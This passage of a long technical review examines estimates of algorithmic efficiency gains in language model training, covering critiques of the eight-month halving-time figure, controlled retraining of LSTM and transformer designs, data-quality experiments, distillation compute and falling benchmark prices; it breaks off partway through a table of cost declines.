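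That correction would lengthen an eight-month halving time to six years and shrink the 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023 to about 3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues describe it as about an order of magnitude, which is true of the yearly growth rate but far understates the reduction in the total gain.

Whitfill calls the calculation "very much a first-pass argument", because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

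Much of it probably comes from their decision to set the irreducible loss to zero, because their exponent then applies to the total loss, while the experimental exponent applies only to the data term. In the earlier example of a model with 1 billion parameters, the data term was 0.36 out of a total loss of 2.53. Using 1% more text lowers the data term by 0.37% but the total loss by only 0.05%, so an exponent of 0.37 for the data term and one of 0.05 for the total loss can describe the same curve. Ho and colleagues' yearly improvement is also a percentage of the total loss, so dividing it by 0.37 mixes two scales. When they estimated the irreducible loss instead of setting it to zero, the halving time was 5.4 months, far shorter than six years.

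The gap between the exponents is therefore weak evidence that the rate is nine times too high. The selection problem remains. Anson Ho, the criticized paper's first author, calls Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his essay for Epoch AI. Whitfill also found a bug in the paper's code, but fixing it hardly changed the results.

### How much developers differ

Mertens and colleagues estimate the size of these differences by including a separate effect for each major developer in their equation. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show whether those companies had any advantage.

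Models from the same developer also differ widely. After allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, and 186 times as efficiently on a test of difficult mathematics problems. These figures include differences in data and in how developers specialized their models, but those differences belong in Whitfill's ε.

The evidence on the direction of the bias is much weaker. Developers who trained larger models tended to be less efficient, possibly because repeated experiments are easier at small scale. A similar pattern among the older models would make the estimated rate of progress too high. But the relationship was not statistically significant, and it comes from benchmark scores between 2022 and 2025, not the losses that Ho and colleagues used.

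Including a separate effect for each developer removes any lasting difference between companies, which is part of the selection problem. It doesn't remove differences between models from the same company. The results also change greatly with the sample. The last column shows the gain in compute efficiency, between the first and last release periods, that their coefficients imply:

| Sample | Models | Rise in log-odds from ten times the compute | Gain from shared methods |
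| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51-fold |

The 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold gains are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. The 51-fold gain is so large mainly because compute appears to help the larger models less. Among those models, the improvement between periods is similar to that in the full sample (0.80 in log-odds against 0.69), but each tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47, so matching the improvement takes far more compute.

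To avoid the problem, Whitfill suggests running experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm themselves, or finding an outside event that changed how much compute developers used without affecting the quality of their algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly avoids the problem by estimating the value of compute within families of similar models.

### Better text with the same number of tokens

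Even if all developers were equally good, the measured rate would include improvements in data, because scaling laws account for the number of tokens a model trains on but not how much it can learn from them. Benchmark studies have the same limitation, since training compute depends on the number of tokens but not their quality.

For some purposes, it is right to count better data as algorithmic progress, because cleaner text reduces the compute a developer needs. But data may not keep improving the way algorithms do, because improving it can depend on a finite stock of text or on paying experts to write more. Data that a developer keeps private is also harder to copy than an algorithm.

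Better data should affect benchmark scores more than loss. A collection of worked mathematics problems can help a model a lot on a mathematics test but do little to help it predict Wikipedia articles. In an online discussion titled *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, a commenter made this point about the 22,000-fold estimate. One of Gundlach's co-authors said there that their results, which are also based on loss, don't show that data explains whatever their algorithms leave unexplained.

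Ho's essay gives an informal reason to think that data matters a lot. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs, and Ho doubts that their differences could explain a gain that large.

Beren Millidge makes the most direct case for the importance of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of this improvement to a larger dataset that matches the tested skills much more closely. Llama 2 trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge expects that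 Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

The comparison doesn't separate the quality of the text from its quantity, and training on more text also takes more compute. Millidge's other evidence is the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes that most of it came from large AI developers. This shows that developers value data highly, but not how much compute it saves them. Millidge calls the evidence "theoretically just vibes" and proposes settling the matter by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute.

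### Testing datasets with a fixed training recipe

Li, Fang and colleagues (*DataComp-LM*, 2024) had already run the data part of such an experiment. They kept the model design and training method fixed and changed only the training text, most of which came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They scored performance on 22 tasks on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

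Models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens from one of four older public datasets, scored between 34.2 and 36.9. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recognize good documents and kept only the top 10%, which raised the score to 41.0 with the same training compute.

The result depended on which examples of good text were used to train the classifier. The examples that worked best were instructions with responses, together with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. When the examples came from Wikipedia, the score was only 35.7. Many of the test tasks are questions, so text that explains things and answers questions may help partly because it resembles those tasks, as Millidge's argument would predict. Leaked test questions don't seem to be the reason, since the MMLU score was slightly higher after the researchers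 removed passages that overlapped with that test.

Li and colleagues also compared their models with Meta's. One of theirs scored 5 percentage points higher on MMLU than Llama 2 7B with about a seventh of the compute. Another roughly matched Llama 3 8B across 53 tasks with 6.6 times less compute. These comparisons are less controlled because both Meta's data and its training methods differed.

Gundlach and colleagues read the study as claiming a 10-fold gain in efficiency for the new dataset, while most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. The factor of 3 is more relevant to the eight-month estimate, which covers models up to 2023, before the new dataset existed. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 3 is about 11% of a 22,000-fold gain. Data may have contributed more than this over the whole period, because the study compares datasets from roughly 2019 onwards, when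 developers were already collecting web text on a large scale.

### Old and new models on old and new data

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author published *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which describes an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model from the nonprofit Ai2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web collection.

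They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset from scratch with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. They also trained selected combinations with five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, at least three times each, to measure how performance rose with compute. For each combination and budget, they looked for the best balance between parameters and training tokens. Every model used the same tokenizer and context length.

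Loss would not have been a fair measure, because each model would have had an advantage on text similar to its own training data. Patel and Han used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the score of the 2019 one:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
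| --- | --- | --- |
| Better data | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Better model recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

Compounding the yearly figure over six years gives the total gain for both together, which is much smaller than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because a model that adds a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add up in benchmark scores don't necessarily multiply in compute. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 recipe and dataset, the newer recipe reduces compute 3.7-fold with the old data but only about 1.25-fold with the new data. A Shapley calculation, which averages over the two orders in which the improvements can be added, attributes about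 72% of the combined gain to data on a logarithmic scale.

The experiment supports Millidge's view, at least for small models and this type of test. But the results depend heavily on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a later and more varied dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because much of that material doesn't help with questions in ordinary English. The ranking might well be different on a coding benchmark.

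They also expect their error bars for the model recipes to be too narrow, because they tuned little besides the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each training step. A recipe with poorly chosen settings would look less efficient than it is. They suggest that many model improvements matter mainly by making very large training runs possible. A technique that stops training from failing on thousands of chips saves no compute in a run small enough to succeed without it.

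It is unclear whether better data would matter more or less at larger scales. Patel and Han give two reasons to expect it to matter less. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can absorb much more of it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same documents many times.

On the other hand, their experiment barely tests the benefit of a bigger dataset. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 10¹⁹-FLOP run uses about 6 billion, so the old dataset is large enough. A 10²²-FLOP run would use about 180 billion and would have to go through OpenWebText 20 times. The newer web collections are far larger, which would be a major advantage at that scale. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that dataset quality carries over between scales. They compared ten ways of selecting data, and the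 scores with 412-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with the scores at 6.9 billion parameters. The scores with 2.8-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.98 with those same scores.

The combined gain of 1.57-fold a year corresponds to a halving time of about 18 months, much slower than the eight-month estimate. Patel and Han's experiment leaves out better tokenizers, longer contexts, synthetic data, text written by experts, and any gains that appear only at larger scales. It also covers different years from the eight-month estimate and uses benchmarks instead of loss. The experiment can therefore show which of two sources contributed more under its own conditions, but it can't reliably measure the overall rate.

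Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had guessed at a similar division in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matches GPT-2 on the same 22 tasks that Li and colleagues used, and training costs $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes splits this 600-fold drop into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40-fold, and data accounts for slightly more than half of that on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes has no experience training language models and chose the numbers as a plausible fit, so the fact that they are close to Patel and Han's results is only mild support.

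### The compute that trained the teacher

In distillation, a smaller "student" model either learns to reproduce the probabilities a larger "teacher" model gives or trains on text the teacher generated, which is one form of synthetic data. Studies usually leave out the compute that went into the teacher, so the student can look efficient even when nobody has found a better way to train a model from scratch.

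DistilBERT, for example, has 66 million parameters, compared with 110 million for its teacher, BERT. According to *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019), its training took about 90 hours on eight graphics processors, or 720 processor-hours. The paper compares this with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT that trained for one day on 1,024 similar processors, or 24,576 processor-hours. DistilBERT therefore used about 2.9% as many processor-hours as RoBERTa. Epoch AI gives DistilBERT's training compute as 3% of the original BERT's, but that number matches the comparison with RoBERTa, so the saving over BERT itself may have been smaller.

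Suppose a teacher model takes 100 units of compute to train and a student model takes 3. Counting only the student gives a 33-fold saving. Someone starting with neither model would need 103 units to produce the student, which is more than training the teacher alone. If ten students share the teacher, each takes 13 units in total, and if a hundred share it, each takes 4. The saving is real only for those who already have a teacher or can use one to train many students.

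Running the teacher also takes compute. Processing a token takes about two operations per teacher parameter, while training the student on it takes about six per student parameter. With a teacher the size of BERT and a student the size of DistilBERT, running the teacher on every training token adds 56% to the student's training compute. With a 400-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, running the teacher takes about 17 times as much compute as training the student. The formula 6ND, applied to the student's parameters and tokens, includes none of the teacher's compute.

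The effect can be large in real data. Mertens and colleagues tracked the least training compute with which a major developer scored 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing. It fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and training what remained to imitate the original. That 10^21.4 FLOP is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on roughly 100 billion tokens, whereas the original had trained on trillions. Much of the 50-fold fall therefore depends on leaving out the larger model's compute.

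Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. A study of how quickly others catch up, such as Scher's, can leave it out because it has already been spent, though Scher notes that this assumes access to a suitable teacher, which developers can restrict. A forecast of how far the most capable models will advance has to include it, because somebody must train the best model before anyone can distill it. Distillation may have contributed even to the most capable models, since Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

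Distillation is probably not the main explanation for the fast rates, since Ho and colleagues' loss-based study and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* both tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress. Adding those models back slightly lowered the Rosetta Stone estimate, whereas distillation should have raised it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some distilled models probably stayed in the sample.

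## Retraining old and new methods under controlled conditions

The most direct way to measure how much compute a method saves is to train models with and without it while keeping everything else the same. Patel and Han did this for transformer recipes from 2019 onwards. Gundlach and colleagues went further back, to the LSTM, a recurrent network that many language models used before 2017. They wanted to know which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues inferred from published losses.

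The researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models. They think most of the rest comes from the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with compute. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and a November 2026 revision kept this argument but halved the total gain the paper could explain.

### Removing one innovation at a time

An ablation experiment replaces one part of a working system with an older version of that part and measures how much worse the system does. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and trained it on 20 tokens per parameter. For each replacement, they retuned the learning rate and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so these models predict text very badly by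 current standards.

| Newer component | Older component | What it does | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | Keeps signals inside the network at a steady size | 1.87 |
| AdamW | SGD | Decides how to adjust the parameters at each step | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Tells the model where each token is in the text | 1.44 |
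| SwiGLU | GeLU | Transforms signals within each layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | Does the normalizing with a simpler formula | 1.09 |
| Cosine schedule | Inverse-square-root schedule | Shrinks the training steps over time | under 1.05 |

The researchers also built a "Retro" transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reversing four changes at once: the position encoding, the type and placement of normalization, the function within each layer and the learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than the Retro transformer and 21.7 times less than an LSTM. The measured reductions were only 1.33 times and 7.9 times, respectively.

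Ablations that swap a single modern component for an older one can exaggerate what the newer one contributed, because the old component may do more damage in a network whose other parts are modern. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T because the parts around it don't suit it.

How much they exaggerate depends on the measurement method. The gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes, but the single-component gains do not. Individual training runs give gains of 2.7 over the Retro transformer and 5.9 over the LSTM. Dividing 5.9 by 2.7 gives a gain of about 2.2 for the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer. Multiplying that by 3.55 predicts a total gain of 7.8, which isn't far above the measured 5.9.

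Another experiment, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), found little interaction between layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention. Adding all three to a small GPT-2-style model gave a gain of 3.48, close to the 3.65 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. In a model about twice the size, the gain was 1.80, compared with a predicted 1.92.

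Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers for three improvements that are hard to test in tiny models. They used a gain of a factor of 2 for the mixture-of-experts design, which divides part of the network into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. They used 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying these three gains together and then by 7.9 gives about 76.

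The tokenizer estimate may be too high. Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it seems to come from using a tokenizer built for English on text in many languages, which no sensible developer would do. Excluding the tokenizer gain, the total is about 47. With or without it, the gain at small scale is hundreds of times smaller than 22,000.

### The widening gap between LSTMs and transformers

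The researchers next trained each design at eight sizes, up to 11 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. For each design, they took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, subtracted an estimate of the irreducible loss, and fitted a power law to the remainder.

The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold across the range of losses tested, but the curves for the modern and Retro transformers were almost parallel. So the changes since 2017 saved about the same fraction of compute at every size tested, as did using Adam instead of SGD.

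When two curves have different slopes, the gain grows as a power of compute. The paper's total for 2023 implies an exponent of about one third, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about ten times larger.

Some independent evidence supports this. Ho and colleagues predicted losses slightly better when they gave transformers their own scaling exponents. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scale. That study was about speech, though, and Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer ahead even in their smallest comparison.

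Studies of published models usually assume that better methods bring the same gain at every scale. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes this assumption, but an appendix considers the possibility that innovations make capability rise faster with compute, in which case developers with more compute would gain more from them. The researchers left the question for future work.

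### Dividing compute between parameters and text

The paper's other scale-dependent innovation is a better rule for dividing a compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most extra compute should go into a bigger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow as C^0.5. Later research traced the earlier mistake to the use of small models, a parameter count that left out the vocabulary embeddings, and a warm-up period of the same length for every model.

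The mistake costs nothing at the scale where the two rules agree, and costs more as compute grows beyond it. Suppose they agree at 10¹⁸ FLOP, where both recommend 91 million parameters and 1.8 billion tokens. If compute then grows 10,000-fold, to 10²² FLOP, the scaling law with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts these losses:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
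| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan | 76 billion | 22 billion | 0.3 | 2.24 |
| Chinchilla | 9.1 billion | 183 billion | 20 | 2.14 |

A developer following the Chinchilla rule could reach a loss of 2.24 with about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, 4.5 times less than the 10²² FLOP needed under the other rule. If the two rules agree at 10²⁰ FLOP instead, the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed at 10²² FLOP by a factor of only 1.5.

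Gundlach and colleagues also used formulas to calculate the saving without training models, and got 3.7-fold at the compute they use for 2023. The later version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives 1.25- to 1.6-fold. Different assumptions about where the two rules agree could explain much of that difference. In Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, the saving stays below 10-fold for most budgets between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

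### Rebuilding the gain at 2023 compute

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they use as the compute frontier in 2023. At that scale, they estimate, a transformer that follows the Kaplan rule is 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. The Chinchilla rule multiplies this by 3.7. The innovations with a constant gain, mainly mixture of experts and the four changes reversed in the Retro transformer, multiply it by about 2.6:

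352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360 (the factors are rounded).

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of this. Some of the numbers changed a good deal between the two versions of the paper:

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest and largest measured gain over the LSTM | 6.28 and 26 | 7.9 and 29 |
| LSTM to Kaplan-style transformer, at 2023 compute | 725 | 352 |
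| Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Innovations with a constant gain | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total gain | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Gain per year, 2012–2023 | 2.23 | 2.1 |
| Scale-dependent share | 89% | 88% |
| Remaining gap to 22,000 | 3.2-fold | 6.5-fold |

The older total still appears in some places, including Gundlach and colleagues' abstract on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

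The measured gains rose slightly in the revision, while the extrapolated gain from the transformer fell by half. A small change in the slope of a fitted line makes a large difference far beyond the data. The 3.7 figure hardly affects the total. The researchers used it to adjust their Retro transformer's results to the Kaplan rule, so a different value would only shift some of the gain from one of the two steps to the other.

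Better data and tokenizers could explain most of the remaining gap. If they contributed 3-fold and 1.6-fold, as in the small-scale total, a gap of only about 1.4-fold would remain. The first version of the paper came within about 3-fold of the estimate even though it left out the methods that let models read much longer texts, which should explain some of the gain. This made Byrnes suspect minor errors elsewhere in the paper. The wider gap in the revision leaves more room for the missing methods.

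The gap also depends on which years are compared. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain covers the nine years from 2014 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues spread their 3,360-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012. At Ho and colleagues' halving time of 7.5 months, the gain over eleven years would be about 200,000-fold, and the gap would be about 60-fold. Alternatively, the 3,360-fold gain could be spread over the same nine years, since a basic LSTM was available in both 2012 and 2014. The gap would then stay at 6.5-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues' yearly gain would rise from 2.1-fold to about 2.5-fold.

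The estimated gain also depends on the amount of compute assumed. The 1.3 × 10²² FLOP used here comes from a trend line through notable models, but Chinchilla had already used about 45 times as much in 2022. If the transformer's advantage grows as the cube root of compute, the total gain at Chinchilla's scale would be about 3.5 times larger, which would close much of the gap.

The reconstruction comes within a factor of 6.5 of the regression, but this is not very strong evidence for it, because the regression's interval includes any gain of about 30-fold or more. The experiments are more informative about where the gain came from, since they found one large change and many small ones.

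### The choice of reference algorithm

Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, all using the same methods, to show how much the reference algorithm can matter.

Compared with LSTMs trained to the same loss, these models become about 63% more efficient every year, because compute grows about 4.2-fold a year and the transformer's advantage grows with it. They are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, so their yearly progress by that comparison is 0%.

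Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The first is how much more compute an LSTM would need each year to match that year's model. It compounds to about 11-fold over five years, even though nobody has invented anything. In this example, efficiency would stop rising once compute stopped growing, but a forecaster who mistook the first rate for a rate of invention would expect it to keep rising.

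A rate at constant compute avoids this problem, but it applies only to that amount of compute. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a later essay by Gundlach, takes a total gain of 155-fold at about 10¹⁸ FLOP from the research. Spread over 2012 to 2023, that is 1.58-fold a year, or a halving time of about 18 months. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, spreads the same gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a halving time of about 13 months. Most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, so the average rate depends heavily on which years around that switch are included.

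### Problems with the extrapolation

The argument relies on extrapolating LSTM performance far beyond the largest LSTM runs, which used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the compute assumed for 2023. If the transformer's advantage grew with compute (C) as C^0.25 beyond that point, instead of roughly C^0.33, the estimated total for 2023 would be about 2.5 times smaller.

The growth might not follow a single power law. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that the strength of the scale dependence might change with scale. The experiments were small because the project had little compute.

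The LSTMs may also not have been as good as they could have been. Gundlach and colleagues could check their transformer results against other research. The transformers' loss fell with training compute C as C^(−0.094), and the exponent of 0.094 is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that an earlier study had found with the same tokenizer. They had no comparable check for the LSTMs because they found very little research on scaling them.

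They did help the LSTMs by tuning the learning rate as carefully as for the transformers and by switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and was standard for LSTMs when datasets were small. Switching off dropout cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

Other choices may have held the LSTMs back. All had a single layer, which did better than two at the sizes tested but might not at much larger sizes. Training also traced the LSTMs' errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could learn from the full 128-token passage. If distant words matter more as loss falls, this difference could make the LSTMs' curve look too flat.

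Tuning can greatly affect comparisons between optimizers. A 2025 study by Teodora Srećković and colleagues found only a small difference between SGD and Adam for training transformers when the settings were right, though many researchers had believed SGD was inherently much worse. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could also shrink the gaps they measured, or even change the slopes.

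Recurrent networks can also scale well after a redesign. *xLSTM: Extended Long Short-Term Memory* (2024) introduced a modernized LSTM, and *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that it performs competitively with transformers. Gundlach and colleagues left out xLSTM because they wanted a baseline from before the transformer. That is reasonable for a historical comparison, but their result therefore applies only to the LSTMs of that period.

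The experiments used 128-token passages, which capture little of how text length affects transformers, and this could bias the comparison in either direction. In longer texts, a transformer has more earlier words to draw on, but relating them to one another takes more compute. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* finds that this work takes up a growing share of a transformer's compute as texts get longer, while the equivalent share stays modest for xLSTM.

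The translation results in the original transformer paper allow a rough check at a larger scale. From them, Sanderson and colleagues calculate that the best earlier systems had needed 23 times as much compute as a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 52 times as much as one trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 52-fold figure probably overstates the gain because the earlier system was an ensemble, a set of separately trained models that make predictions together. These results support a large advantage for transformers, but a smaller one than the gain of about 91-fold that the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gave for the compute frontier of 2017. The comparison is also inexact because not all the earlier systems were LSTMs.

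Scale dependence also can't explain some recent progress. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely explanation, although better data could also change the slope of the scaling curve. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data or post-training, and their study ends before reasoning models appeared.

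### Which other innovations depend on scale

Sanderson and colleagues call an innovation compute-independent if it helps at every scale and compute-dependent if it helps mainly with more compute. Using results from earlier papers, they classify the transformer (estimated gain of 20 to 50), mixture of experts (7 to 11) and sparse attention (4.8 to 7) as compute-dependent. They classify layer normalization and rotary encoding as compute-independent, with an estimated gain of about 1.7 each.

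The researchers then tested several innovations on GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two of these changed attention, the step in which a transformer relates tokens to one another. Sparse attention limits which earlier tokens each token can draw on, and multi-query attention shares some of the calculations to save memory.

| Innovation | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
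| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods hurt the smaller model and did little harm to the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. The gains reported for the larger model may be too low. With either method, it ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, so both gains should be at least 1 by the paper's definition.

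The methods labelled compute-independent helped at both model sizes, but they helped the larger model less. If the benefit kept shrinking as models grew, these methods would contribute little to the largest models. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also stopped training after 50,000 steps, although they estimate that the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge.

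Patel and Han measured their 3.7-fold gain from newer model recipes using a hundred times more compute than the largest LSTM runs. The gain fits the view that improvements to the transformer since its invention have been modest, though it is larger than the 1.33-fold gain Gundlach and colleagues measured for four changes. One recipe, GPT-NeoX, did better than GPT-2 in the smaller runs and worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han think this apparent scale effect may be noise in the benchmarks, since GPT-NeoX had a lower loss on held-out text.

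More evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Gundlach estimates that methods of this kind improved by about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 30-fold in total. Data and model size stay fixed, so the estimate excludes gains from better text. Nearly all the speed-up in the contest came from using fewer operations, and about 1.1-fold came from running them faster.

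The speedrun methods saved about as much compute in models with 1.5 billion parameters as in models with 124 million, and if anything slightly more in the smaller models. This supports the finding that most individual innovations don't become more valuable with scale. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun contest, has said that some of the methods are unlikely to work in larger models.

The speedrun also suggests that the ablations missed some of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach thinks the paper probably left out some innovations from those years. But the 6.77 figure applies the speedrun's average rate for 2019 to 2026 to those four years, so it is too high if progress was faster after 2023.

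None of these larger tests includes an LSTM, so they leave the main extrapolation untested. They do raise doubts about the constant 2-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assign to mixture of experts. Forethought cites two studies that found much larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. If these studies are right, the series of mixture-of-experts models in the earlier example would improve every year even relative to dense transformers.

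The revised paper says that newer ways of increasing the number of experts might be scale-dependent, but excludes them because they came after 2023. They would therefore make scale-dependent innovations more important in recent progress, but would not fill the gap in the reconstruction.

Some methods become less useful with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, reports that removing poor text helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. This fits Patel and Han's suspicion that better data matters less for large models.

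Reinforcement learning probably works better at larger scale too, but the evidence is indirect. The method strengthens whatever a model did in its successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds learns little from it. Forethought reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than larger ones that trained for longer, but knows of no study that measures the compute-equivalent gain of reinforcement learning at different scales. Ho also cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues, in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves.

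*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test. It varied model size, the amount of pre-training and the amount of reinforcement learning to find the best way to divide a compute budget. As budgets grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. The paper doesn't extend the trend beyond the compute it tested, and even its 680-million-parameter model is far smaller than commercial reasoning models.

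## Prices, company statements and internal records

The controlled experiments covered only small models, and the leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use to train large ones. Other evidence about large models comes from the prices companies charge, their statements about progress, and internal data that Anthropic has shown to METR.

### Following the price of a fixed score

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because of cheaper chips and competition between sellers. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT tried to estimate how much of the fall remains after removing both effects.

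The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025 and come from archived pages of Artificial Analysis's website, using the cheapest seller for each model. Epoch AI recorded how many tokens each model read and produced on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Multiplying the tokens by their prices gives the cost of running the whole benchmark. The price per token alone would make reasoning models look too cheap, because they produce much more text.

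The researchers then fitted the equation

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(p/(1 − p)) + β₂ × t,

where p is the score and t is the date in years. β₂ shows how fast the cost changes when the score stays the same. If β₂ is −1.5, for example, the cost of a given score falls by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, each year. The main results use only the best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both score and cost.

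To limit the effect of competition, they repeated the fit with open models only. Anyone can download and run these models, so companies that sell access to them can't charge much more than the cost of running them. Finally, they divided the result by 1.43 to account for hardware getting cheaper.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost, all best-value models | Open models only | Open models, adjusted for hardware (90% interval) |
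| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
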